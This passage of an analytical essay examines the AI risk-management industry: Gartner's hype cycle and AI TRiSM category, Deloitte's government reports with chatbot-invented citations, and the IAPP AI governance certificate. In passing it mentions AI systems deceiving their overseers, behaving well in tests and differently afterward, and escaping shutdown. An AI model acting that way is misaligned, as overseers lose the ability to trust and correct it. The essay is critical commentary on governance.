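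The curve has defenders. Lee Rainie, who directed internet and technology research at the Pew Research Center, conceded that it is not specifically based on data but said that the judgment of Gartner's analysts often matches that of other elite observers. This agreement is some evidence of good judgment, but it is weaker than it appears because many of those observers read Gartner. Some people use the curve despite its flaws. *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, from the software company Pragmatic Coders, calls the model flawed but still bases investment advice on it, adding forecasts from four chatbots.

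### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

An inaccurate forecast can still change what people do. Borup, Brown, Konrad and colleagues (2006) argued in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* that expectations about a technology are part of how it gets built. A promise about what the technology will soon do attracts funding and recruits, and the people who took the money have to deliver, so the promise becomes a list of tasks. Competitors who believe the promise also start work, for fear of being left behind.

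The standard example is Moore's law, the 1965 observation by Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers used the forecast partly as a schedule, and each invested enough to keep up because it expected the others to. But chips also kept improving because physics allowed it, and many other promised technologies failed despite people's belief in them, because of physical limits or too little demand. The theory is better at explaining why investment comes early than which technologies will work.

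In *The Business of Expectations* (2010), Neil Pollock and Robin Williams applied this idea to Gartner and called industry analysts "promissory organizations," meaning firms that sell claims about the future. Their fieldwork among analysts, vendors and buyers also showed that once analysts settle what a category such as customer relationship management covers, vendors describe their products in those terms and buyers use them to draw up shortlists. A vendor whose product falls between two categories has trouble getting shortlisted.

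Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that only 17 percent of organizations had deployed AI agents, but more than 60 percent expected to within two years. Hyland's page opens with a similar figure: 42 percent plan to deploy them in the next 12 months. A manager who reads these figures learns mostly what other managers intend to do, and may decide to do the same as a result.

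Gartner's gloomier labels seem to have had little influence on budgets. TechRepublic's *Gartner* reported in 2025 that Gartner saw generative AI entering the Trough of Disillusionment but forecast that spending on it would rise by 76.4 percent to $644 billion. Spending on AI did keep climbing, though the Trough should have slowed it if a technology's place on the curve strongly steered budgets.

### Management fashion

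Eric Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) starts from managers' need to look competent. Employers, investors and colleagues expect managers to use techniques that are both rational and new. Managers often cannot tell which techniques work, so they look to people who claim to know: consultants, management gurus, business schools and the business press. These suppliers compete to spot what worries managers, package a technique for it and persuade managers that sensible companies are adopting it. The fashion fades when the technique no longer looks new, whether or not it worked, and the suppliers need another one.

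His main evidence concerns quality circles, small groups of workers who meet regularly to find and solve problems in their own work. American companies adopted the practice from Japan around 1980, when Japanese manufacturers were outcompeting them. Edward Lawler and Susan Mohrman reported in 1985 that more than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies had tried quality circles. By 1987, according to another survey, over 80 percent of the companies that had adopted them in the early 1980s had dropped them. Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild (1999) counted and analyzed articles about quality circles, and found that the number rose to a peak early in the 1980s and then fell. Articles written during the rise were emotional and uncritical, and the careful, qualified ones came mostly during the decline, when fewer people were reading about the subject.

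The same wave could arise without any gurus. David Strang and Michael Macy (2001) simulated companies that copied the success stories they heard about and dropped a technique when their own results disappointed them, and this alone produced sudden booms and collapses. The quality circle record alone is therefore not enough to establish that consultants and journalists drove the fashion. The change in the tone of the articles is better evidence for Abrahamson's view, because it concerns what the suppliers wrote.

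Fashion theory and the hype cycle predict a similar rise and fall but a different ending. On Gartner's curve, disappointment leads to understanding and then to steady use. In Abrahamson's fashion theory, a new technique replaces the old one. If The Economist's estimate is roughly right, technologies that fall into the trough follow the fashion pattern more often than Gartner's. Safeguards may be especially likely to do so, because buyers can rarely see whether they work.

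### AI TRiSM, from coinage to product label

Gartner's main category for AI risk is "AI trust, risk and security management," or AI TRiSM. The firm's analysts, including Avivah Litan, were promoting it by 2022, and in October of that year Gartner named it one of its top technology trends for 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the label predates the public alarm about chatbots. Gartner cited a survey of American, British and German organizations in which 41 percent had already experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident.

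Gartner then published a market guide, a report that describes a product category and lists representative vendors. Start-ups selling AI security and governance software issued press releases announcing their inclusion and began to describe their products as AI TRiSM. Gartner had named a problem and defined the products that address it, and it could advise both the buyers and the sellers of those products, though its advice may still have been good.

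Gartner's definition has changed since its early version, which covered governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy and data protection. The list in Gartner (2025), a press release about that year's AI chart, adds safety, security and privacy and drops robustness and efficacy. The release also describes four layers of technical capabilities that support a company's policies. These are AI governance, which includes keeping an inventory of the AI in use; runtime inspection and enforcement, which is software that checks what goes into and comes out of a model and can block it; information governance, which controls what data the AI can reach; and the ordinary security of the underlying computers.

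A hospital could use such software to stop employees from pasting patient records into a public chatbot. But if the hospital's sepsis software missed a fifth of cases, the filter would not detect the problem, because a missed case produces nothing to block. Gartner's list includes reliability, but testing it requires patient data and clinical knowledge that a general product probably lacks.

Because the layers enforce a company's own policies, they largely don't address harm that those policies permit. They also largely leave out many of the risks that most worry AI safety researchers, such as models that help someone make a biological weapon, models that deceive the people overseeing them, and developers racing each other to build systems that nobody can control. A hospital or a bank can do little about most of these, so a buyer's catalog can reasonably omit them. But a board that has paid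 for "trust, risk and security" may believe it has covered AI risk in general.

Corporate risk officers also tend to think first of their own companies. Gartner (2026) reported in November that miscalculating the company's AI strategy and losing out to competitors that use AI had newly entered the top five emerging risks in its quarterly survey. The fear of competitors gives a company a reason to adopt AI faster.

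### Where AI risk work stands on the charts

In its 2025 hype cycle for AI, Gartner put AI TRiSM and AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations and forecast that TRiSM would reach mainstream adoption within five years. It put generative AI in the Trough of Disillusionment, as it also does in *Understanding the Hype Cycle*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Entering the Trough | Applications such as coding assistants on the Slope; nothing on the Plateau |
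| AI agents | Peak | Peak |
| AI risk work | AI TRiSM at the Peak | Governance and security for agents spread along the curve |

The risk category is harder to follow in 2026. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) still lists AI TRiSM as an example under AI engineering. Gartner's (2026) public summary of the main AI chart, released in October, instead discusses AI governance and "AI observability," meaning tools that detect silent failures and plausible but wrong outputs. The summary doesn't give their positions on the chart, and Gartner asks for contact details before showing more. The agent chart has separate entries for agentic AI governance and agentic AI security.

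The new names could reflect fashion or a real change in the technology. An agent that can spend money and delete files needs an identity, permissions and a spending limit, which mattered little for software that only scored loan applications. The subject still gets attention. In November 2026 the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost counted four AI governance items among Gartner's ten technology trends for 2027, in *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势*.

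### The case for a shared label

A compliance officer can more easily ask for money for a category that the chief information officer has seen on a Gartner chart than for making AI "safer." The label helps her identify which vendors to compare, and it gives the vendors a reason to compete on something other than their AI's capabilities. It also reaches people who would never read a research paper on AI safety. Gartner now tells its clients to treat governance as a prerequisite for expanding their use of agents, advice that would probably reach fewer chief information officers if it came from a safety researcher. Gartner also forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls.

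All this makes it plausible that the AI TRiSM label has brought money to risk work, though no one seems to have measured how much, or whether companies that bought AI TRiSM products had fewer incidents. In 2022, Gartner forecast that organizations putting AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a 50 percent improvement by 2026 in adoption, business goals and user acceptance. These are benefits to the company's AI program, and the forecast did not include a decline in harm.

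The label's position on the hype cycle could also hurt the work it helps fund. A technology that slides into the Trough has usually disappointed its users in ways they noticed. But a safeguard that works gives users nothing to notice, and a finance chief may cut it simply because the excitement has passed. According to Gartner's figures, that could happen while the share of organizations running AI agents rises from 17 percent to more than 60 percent.

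## Deloitte's erroneous government reports and the business of AI consulting

Every client gets the same advice from a Gartner chart, so managers who want advice about their own organization often hire a consulting firm. In 2025 Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, gave two governments reports that cited nonexistent research. In both cases the firm had used AI on the citations. Deloitte also sells advice on using AI responsibly, so it presumably knew this risk better than its clients did.

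### The Australian welfare review

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a partly automated system that can suspend or cut the benefits of unemployed people who miss requirements such as job applications. In December 2024 the country's employment department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000 (US$290,000), to check whether the system complied with the law and the department's policies. The 237-page final report was dated July 4, 2025.

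Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. He concluded at once that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review published the story on August 22.

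The newspaper's questions appear in emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Crawford had confirmed that she never wrote two books that the footnotes attributed to her. A social security article attributed to another academic, Carolyn Adams, did not seem to exist either. Five days later the newspaper asked about *Amato*, a court case over "robodebt," an earlier government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients who often didn't owe it. Deloitte had quoted the judge as ruling that officials cannot reduce someone's entitlements on "an assumption unsupported by evidence." The court order contains neither that sentence nor paragraphs with the numbers Deloitte gave. The report also misspelled the judge's name and in three places gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

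Deloitte first proposed to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources." That evening it assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. But the account of *Amato* in the body of the report also contained errors, as Deloitte acknowledged a month later.

Deloitte's first corrections were odd too. It replaced six citations to various pages of one nonexistent Crawford book with a single chapter she had written with two colleagues. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If an author can replace a source with a quite different one without changing the sentence it supports, the claim probably came from neither, though it may still be true.

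### Two uses of AI

In a September 2 letter to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, Deloitte said it had used AI for two purposes. The first was to analyze the welfare system's computer code with a tool built on ChatGPT. The employment department had assessed and agreed to the proposal to do this, and it hosted the tool itself. The second was to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations, which Deloitte's staff did at the end with ChatGPT and the firm's in-house chatbot, MyAssist.

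The second use can lead to invented references because a language model writes whatever text is likely to come next. References follow a regular pattern of author, title, publisher and page, so a model completing a partial one can easily fit the pattern while citing a book that doesn't exist. MyAssist also ran partly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already more than two years old.

The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on disclosing AI use to clients. The department demanded that Deloitte refund the last installment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the total.

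The corrected report appeared on October 3 and disclosed the use of AI to analyze the code. In *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Rudge calls this a confession and argues that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI." If Deloitte's letter is accurate, he blamed the wrong tool, since the fake references came from the formatting work. But the letter also supports his worry, because Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output of both the code tool and MyAssist and had not found all the errors. It would be much harder for an outsider to spot that an AI had misread a rule in the code that wrongly suspends people's payments than to look up a cited book.

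Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood. That may well be right, because whether a computer system follows the law doesn't depend on what an academic wrote about the rule of law. The errors in the legislation Deloitte cited are harder to excuse, because the purpose of the review was to compare the system with the legislation. Officials who checked the report found that it cited sections of the Social Security (Administration) Act that do not exist (42UC to 42UO).

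In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed." Six weeks earlier it had told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. Karp, writing in the Australian Financial Review, found new citation errors in the corrected report, and two academics questioned whether their work, which it now cited, was relevant. The government replaced the report again in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

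### Why the client did not catch the errors

Three days before the report's final date, an official from the client emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems in the footnotes, according to correspondence also released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The check was close enough to find stray spaces in web addresses, but it could not catch the invented books because they had no links to break.

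After the first news story, officials searched for the sources one by one and marked each as accurate or in need of review. This needed no special expertise, and it turned up many problems that the newspaper had not mentioned. But the officials missed some errors, even though they were looking for them and already had reason to suspect AI. They twice marked an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney as accurate, although Deloitte's two documents placed it in different journals. They also passed a footnote that ended in a string of repeated website names joined by "+2," which is what ChatGPT's source labels often look like when someone copies its answer.

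A specialist in Australian welfare law could probably have caught the worst errors in a day, as Rudge did without being paid. The department had some reason not to hire one. Consulting advice is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after they receive it, and the department was paying for an independent review so that it would not have to rely on its own judgment. Paying a second expert to check the report would have added to the cost, and Deloitte's reputation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

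Checking all 141 footnotes in the final report would have cost Deloitte about A$10,600, if each took 15 minutes and an hour of a junior consultant's time costs A$300 (both figures are guesses). A firm that cared only about money, and risked losing only the last installment of its fee, A$97,600, would skip the check if it thought the chance of exposure was below about 11 percent (10,600/97,600). If it had to refund the whole fee, as the Greens senator Barbara Pocock demanded, the threshold would be 2.4 percent.

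A firm like Deloitte also risks its reputation, which is worth far more than one fee. According to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the partner responsible for the report was leaving by December 2025, and the finance department had asked every federal agency that had recently hired Deloitte whether it had concerns about the firm's work. The department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

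Losing that place would hurt Deloitte's business. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists the government's consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more in the second half of 2025. At least four were Deloitte's, worth about A$26.8 million in total. One of them, for advice on property, was with the finance department, so the department investigating Deloitte was also its client. According to the same briefing, nobody had reported a breach of the supplier code of conduct on any contract of this size, but the welfare review was too small to be on the list.

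### The Canadian health plan

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. On November 22, 2025, the local news outlet The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the plan's citations were false or appeared to be.

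Some of these citations supported claims about costs. Deloitte cited a study of the cost-effectiveness of a program to retain rural nurses as evidence that financial incentives save money compared with recruiting and training new staff. Martha MacLeod, a supposed author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Deloitte cited another paper to support the claim that recruiting locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, one of its seven supposed authors, said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the others. Both claims are plausible, and other research may support them, but the citations would have led a health minister choosing between bonuses and recruitment drives to think that somebody had measured the difference.

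Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. A spokesperson said the firm had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). This defense is odd, because a consultant who had read a study and relied on it would have little need for AI to support the citation. The phrase suggests, though it does not prove, that someone wrote the claims first and looked for references afterward.

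The province's health department defended the plan by pointing to its forecasts of how many workers each occupation would need, which the false citations did not affect. That is a reasonable defense of the forecasts, but not of the advice on recruitment.

The government first directed Deloitte to check its own citations. According to *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026), officials also showed Deloitte their draft reply to the press, and the firm asked for a small edit. The department says it consulted Deloitte only about the timing of the review. The health minister was uncomfortable with the statement and wrote her own.

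A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which opened an investigation and then dropped it in May 2026. The regulator had jurisdiction over Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that isn't registered with the regulator. The cover of the plan says only "Deloitte". Ryan Stack, who teaches accounting at Acadia University, told Brake that the consulting arm benefits from the audit arm's reputation without facing the same scrutiny. In Spence's signaling model, the name is informative when auditors use it because they can lose their licenses for bad work, but the consultants who share the name have no such license.

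Deloitte Canada later accepted full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations but did not answer questions about a refund (Brake, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). In October, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a third government, Western Australia, wanted its money back for a university report with fake references and wrong sums. The wrong sums matter more because they are hard to dismiss as a problem with the footnotes.

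### What governments changed

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates ten days after the Deloitte story broke, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Since January 2026, bidders have had to declare every intended use of AI, and the province may refuse a use, change it or audit it. A scandal two months earlier, over AI-generated errors in the province's education plan, had not produced these rules. The second scandal may have pushed the province to act, or it may have found it easier to write rules for contractors, since the education plan's writers blamed its errors on the government's own staff.

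Australia's federal government now requires companies on its main consulting panels to disclose planned AI use when they bid. It is also adding contract clauses that make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. Under new templates from the Department of Finance, an agency can prohibit a contractor from using AI. If it allows AI, the contractor may use only the systems the agency approves, must check their output and must keep detailed records.

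These rules would have made Deloitte's undisclosed use of AI for formatting a clear breach of contract and made it easier to recover the fee. They would have done less to prevent the errors, because Deloitte already had a policy of telling clients about AI use, had trained its whole team to check AI output against the sources, and had asked permission for the riskier-sounding use. Like Deloitte's own policies, the new templates make the contractor responsible for checking, and they do not tell an agency to look up a sample of the references before it pays.

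The speed of the Canadian change supports the idea that officials adopt safeguards in response to events. Warnings that language models invent sources were common well before 2025, but both governments added the warning to their standard contracts within months of news coverage of invented sources in reports written for them.

### Selling AI while advising on its risks

Deloitte said in September 2025 that it would invest US$3 billion in generative AI through its 2030 fiscal year. The next month, while Deloitte was refunding the Australian government, the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would make its model Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff. Accenture, a rival, reported US$5.9 billion in new generative AI contracts for the year to August 2025, almost double the previous year's US$3 billion.

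These firms tell clients what to do with AI, build the systems and advise on the risks. The chief executive of Deloitte Canada has described the firm as helping organizations "develop, train, and deploy generative AI models safely." The health plan with the false citations recommended generative AI to support clinical decisions. Canada's federal employment department had also hired Deloitte for C$1.1 million to help design its process for developing and deploying AI. The department kept the contract after the errors came out, with penalties if Deloitte breaks the terms, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

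It can make sense to buy AI systems and advice on their risks from the same firm. People who build AI systems learn how they fail, and a risk adviser who has never deployed one may write a policy that nobody can follow. But the firm has a conflict of interest because it also sells the systems, and it will rarely conclude that the client should not use AI for the job. Partnerships with AI developers add a milder bias, since consultants who use one company's model every day will tend to recommend that model.

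AI also pushes down the price of advice, because clients who know that software can draft a report in an hour will want to pay less for it. Consultants can protect their profit by doing less of the work that clients can't see, such as checking. Pocock called the Australian report "expensive corner-cutting disguised as consultancy." Finance department officials seem to have feared the same thing, since they asked Deloitte what it had done to make sure that its other work didn't contain similar undetected errors.

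The surveys that consulting firms publish also influence which AI risks managers think about. The best known is McKinsey's yearly survey on the state of AI. The 2023 edition listed 13 risks of generative AI: inaccuracy, cybersecurity, intellectual property infringement, regulatory compliance, explainability, privacy, displacement of workers, fairness, organizational reputation, national security, physical safety, environmental impact and political stability. Fifty-six percent of respondents considered inaccuracy relevant to their organization, more than any other risk, but only 32 percent were working to reduce it. In the 2025 edition, about half of respondents at organizations using AI had seen it do some harm, most often through inaccuracy.

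The list is fairly broad, and broader than Gartner's, but a manager who worried that an AI agent might deceive its supervisors or exceed its authority would have had to file that under cybersecurity or leave it out. There was also no option for a supplier that uses AI without telling its client. The employment department could have ticked inaccuracy, but its complaint in September 2025 was that nobody had told it about the use of AI.

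### Whether consultants help their clients

Even three incorrect reports are little evidence about consultants in general. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2019) studied 120 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over four years. Trusts that spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient. But struggling trusts may be the most likely to hire consultants, which would produce the same pattern even if the advice was good. The American study of matched hospitals deals with this problem better, and it found no systematic improvement.

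The best evidence for consultants comes from *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), an experiment that gave randomly chosen textile plants in India free advice from an international consulting firm. The consultants spent months getting managers to record defects, maintain machines and keep track of stock. Productivity rose 17 percent in the first year compared with plants that received only a brief assessment. The owners had not already adopted these practices, often because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable.

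Consultants are supposed to bring methods that already work to places that don't use them, as they did here. It helped that the methods had been used for decades and that a plant can count its defects. Few AI safeguards have a record like that, so a consultant who recommends one may be passing on a guess. Looking up the references in a draft is an exception, because it takes little effort, anyone can count the errors it finds, and Deloitte had already trained its staff to do it.

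## The AI Governance Professional certificate

An organization that doesn't want to depend on consultants can put its own staff in charge of AI risk, and since 2024 it has been able to look for a certificate when choosing them. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who manage how organizations handle personal data, sells the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. IAPP started a training course in 2023 and held the first exam at its privacy conference on April 5, 2024. *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification* (Jacob, 2024) gives IAPP's figure of more than 4,000 people who had signed up for the course before that exam, when none of them yet held the certificate.

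### The exam and its price

The exam costs $799, or $649 for IAPP members, according to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. Candidates get two and three quarter hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, at a test center or at home under remote supervision. The exam has no prerequisites, and only 85 of the questions count toward the score, according to IAPP's candidate handbook (2024). An exam board sets the pass mark with the help of statistical analysis, but the handbook gives no pass rate.

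IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. IAPP also sells an online course for $1,195 and the official textbook for $95, so a nonmember who buys everything pays $2,089.

In one sample question from the study guide, candidates identify what makes an AI system explainable. The answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning, and a careful reader who had never worked with AI could get that right. In a harder question, candidates choose which three of five things a company should track once a model is in use. The answers are apparently data drift (a change in the data the model receives), data quality and speed. A hospital could track all three for its sepsis software and still not learn how many cases the software missed, because that requires comparing its alerts with the patients' later diagnoses.

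The certificate lasts two years. To renew it, a holder must report 20 credits of continuing education and either pay $250 or keep up an IAPP membership, which costs $295 a year. There is no second exam. Under the handbook, an hour of podcasts or web conferences earns one credit, up to 12 per term, and a single conference can earn the other eight. Model auditing, testing and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm) also count, but together they earn at most seven credits.

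### What the syllabus covers

The current syllabus took effect on February 2, 2026. It lightly revises IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), which divides the 85 scored questions among four domains. IAPP's list of changes for 2026 includes no new ranges for the number of questions per domain.

| Domain | Questions |
|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 |
| Laws, standards and frameworks that apply to AI | 19–23 |
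| Governing AI development | 21–25 |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 |

Privacy law is a smaller part of the exam than the seller's name suggests. It gets 4 to 6 questions, about as many as all other existing law, such as discrimination and product liability law. Another 5 to 7 cover AI-specific law, which in 2025 meant only the EU AI Act, the European Union's law that sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. Industry standards and tools get 4 to 6, chiefly on the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A candidate could get every privacy law question wrong and still pass on the other 80 or so. Privacy practices also come up in other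 questions, for instance in 6 to 8 on the data used to train and test models.

The ideas that most occupy AI safety researchers are nearly absent from the exam outline. Misalignment, the possibility that a system pursues something other than what people intended, appears once, as "misalignment with objectives," one of three examples of AI risk in a parenthesis. That line is one of four that share 4 to 6 questions. If the exam's writers spread their questions evenly over those lines and examples, a candidate would get less than half a question on misalignment on average. A certificate holder may also take the phrase to mean only that a tool doesn't suit the company's business goals.

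The syllabus lists red teaming, along with audits and security testing, as an example of the periodic tests that an organization should run. It also includes a policy for deactivating a system because of regulatory requirements or performance problems. The policy assumes that the system can be switched off once somebody decides to, which researchers who study loss of control doubt. The syllabus doesn't cover loss of control, deceptive behavior in models, or tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The 2026 version dropped a line on a NIST program for measuring AI safety that was in the 2025 version.

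### A syllabus for deployers, or a narrow idea of risk

Most organizations that employ AIGP holders probably buy their AI or adapt someone else's, and the syllabus suits that work well. A bank that installs a customer service chatbot can do little about the larger dangers of the underlying model, but it can check the vendor's contract, find out which laws apply, train its staff and keep a record of incidents, all of which the exam covers. Houlihan's *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* describes an IAPP conference in October 2026 where the discussion was about risk assessment, accountability, auditability and human oversight. IAPP said its 2025 revision would focus on practical responsibilities rather than theoretical questions.

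This explains the omissions in the deployment domain better than those in the development domain, which makes up at least a quarter of the exam. Candidates have to know how to govern the design, training, testing and release of a model. Most of these models presumably produce credit scores or sales forecasts, but the certificate doesn't distinguish them from large general-purpose models. A certificate holder could therefore oversee the building of either without having studied the possibility that a model behaves well in tests and differently afterward. The line between developers and deployers also matters less than it did, because a company that lets an AI agent read its email and make payments has a small loss-of-control problem of its own. IAPP seems to have noticed, since its 2026 textbook ends with agents and emerging technologies.

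IAPP's members hear about larger AI risks than bias and data protection in the association's news, but not in the exam. In December 2026 IAPP's Washington director devoted a column to AI that helps build its own successors (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). He quoted a warning from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, that AI research could speed up so much that people could no longer understand or react to the catastrophic risks of new systems.

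Legislation seems to move ideas from the news into the syllabus. IAPP left out American state laws in 2025 because they were piecemeal. The main change for 2026, according to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, was to expand the section on the EU AI Act to cover AI laws passed by other legislatures. If that pattern holds, dangerous-capability tests will reach the exam once enough laws require them. That will take a while, since 10 to 15 percent of each exam form changes in a typical year, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*.

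The syllabus is therefore sensible for deployers, but IAPP's claims about the people who pass are more of a problem. IAPP tells prospective candidates that the credential shows a person "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. The study guide makes a similar claim, but it also describes the certificate as showing "a fundamental understanding of AI governance," which fits the exam much better. A board that believes the claim about safety may assume that its certified manager would have raised any serious danger. Nobody appears to have asked boards whether they assume this.

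### Where the holders come from

IAPP doesn't seem to have published the share of AIGP holders who came from privacy work, but its other figures suggest the share is large. IAPP's official textbook, *AI Governance*, has 45 chapter authors. Fourteen list the AIGP after their names, and 13 of them also list an IAPP privacy certificate. Textbook authors are not typical holders, but IAPP recruits from the same pool, having certified privacy staff for years before it sold anything about AI.

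Some employers have also made privacy teams responsible for AI governance. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. Privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22 percent of organizations, legal and compliance teams in another 22 percent, information technology in 17 percent and security in 5 percent. Privacy teams are probably overrepresented, because an organization without one is less likely to have someone who answers a privacy association's survey.

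The report says those teams commonly add questions about AI to the privacy assessment that their organization already does for new software. This is quick, and it means somebody reviews the software before it goes live. But a privacy assessment focuses on whose data a system uses, on what legal basis, and who can see it, so software that handles data lawfully but does its job badly could still do well on it.

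IAPP produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Credo AI's policy director and IAPP's research director signed the foreword, which presents governance as a way of "removing the barriers" to AI adoption. Both organizations earn more when companies set up governance programs, so both benefit from the report's most quotable finding, that 98 percent of organizations expected to need more AI governance staff within a year. IAPP reported alongside it that only 8 percent were recruiting. Organizations often hand the work to existing employees, which explains some of the gap.

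Other results from the survey don't help IAPP's sales. Only 13 percent of respondents named a lack of professional training or certification among their difficulties, while 49 percent named a lack of understanding of AI and the underlying technology. A course could improve that understanding, but a 30-hour course mostly on law and procedure would improve it only a little.

### Whether the certificate separates good from bad

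The AIGP costs less able candidates more, as Spence's condition requires. Everyone pays the same fee, but someone who fails pays again, $625 for a nonmember. Suppose a candidate passes each attempt with probability *p* and studies 30 hours every time. The median salary of people who work only in AI governance was $151,800 in IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), or about $73 an hour, so the study costs $2,190 per attempt. The expected cost of getting the certificate is

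799 + 625(1 − *p*)/*p* + 2,190/*p*.

For an able candidate with *p* = 0.9, this comes to about $3,300, and for a weak one with *p* = 0.4, about $7,200. Both probabilities are invented. These amounts are 1.1 and 2.4 percent of the median salary over the two-year term. The certificate would separate the two candidates only if it raised their pay by a percentage between those figures. If it raised pay by 5 percent, both would get it.

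Retakes also weaken the signal, since an employer who sees the certificate presumably can't see how many attempts it took. On a single attempt, the able candidate is 2.25 times as likely to pass as the weak one. If each can try three times, their chances of earning the certificate are 99.9 and 78.4 percent, and the ratio falls to about 1.27. An employer learns very little from a ratio that low, for the same reason that a lax certifier in the earlier calculation left the buyer more likely than not to hire the wrong adviser.

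The real pass rate may be low enough to make the exam more informative than this. Donna Gallaher, a security executive with more than 20 years' experience and two IAPP privacy certificates, failed it twice (Gallaher, in *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*), so it isn't a formality. But if people like her fail, it may be selecting for something other than competence, and she thinks it favors a legal point of view. In an example from her exam preparation, a system shows bias against a group in testing but stays within the limits the project had set. The approved answer was to convene a committee of stakeholders before going ahead, but she would launch the system and investigate meanwhile.

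I suspect many lawyers would side with the exam here, since a limit set before anyone knew about the bias may be wrong. Gallaher also co-chairs a chapter of an institute that promotes a rival method, which expresses risk in money, and she wants IAPP to teach it. We can't tell from one candidate's experience whether the exam picks the right people, but IAPP could help answer that by publishing pass rates by profession and years of experience.

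IAPP's salary survey found that people with one of its certificates had a higher median salary than those with none, and people with several earned even more. IAPP concedes that this doesn't prove the certificates caused the difference. People with good jobs are more likely to have employers who pay for exams. Even if a certificate does raise pay, that would show only that employers value it.

No published study seems to have tested whether organizations with AIGP holders make better decisions about AI, for example by rejecting more faulty systems or having fewer incidents. The closest evidence is a survey described in TechIntelPro's *TrustArc 2026 report privacy capability lags behind AI adoption*, in which organizations that used recognized frameworks and certifications scored higher on a privacy index. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, designed the index, and the result isn't about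 the AIGP. The best argument for the certificate may be that people learn something from studying, which Spence's model deliberately leaves out. A procurement manager who spends 30 hours on the syllabus will know to ask a vendor about bias tests and incident reports, which she might not have known before.

### ISO 42001 and the question of who certifies experts

The AIGP certifies individuals, while ISO 42001, one of the two ISO standards in its syllabus, is a standard under which organizations can have their AI management systems certified. The management system consists of an organization's policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An outside auditor checks whether these exist and whether the organization follows them, and returns periodically to check again. This is harder to pass by cramming than a multiple-choice exam. But a certified company can still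 run a bad model if its documented procedure for assessing risks misses the most important one.

Firms can also buy some of the evidence ready-made. The site that offers Risk Professionals' *Certified EU AI Governance Professional*, a course with a confusingly similar name to IAPP's certificate, sells sets of template documents for ISO 42001. A small firm may reasonably buy a template to save time, but an auditor then has to work out whether anyone at the firm does what the template describes.

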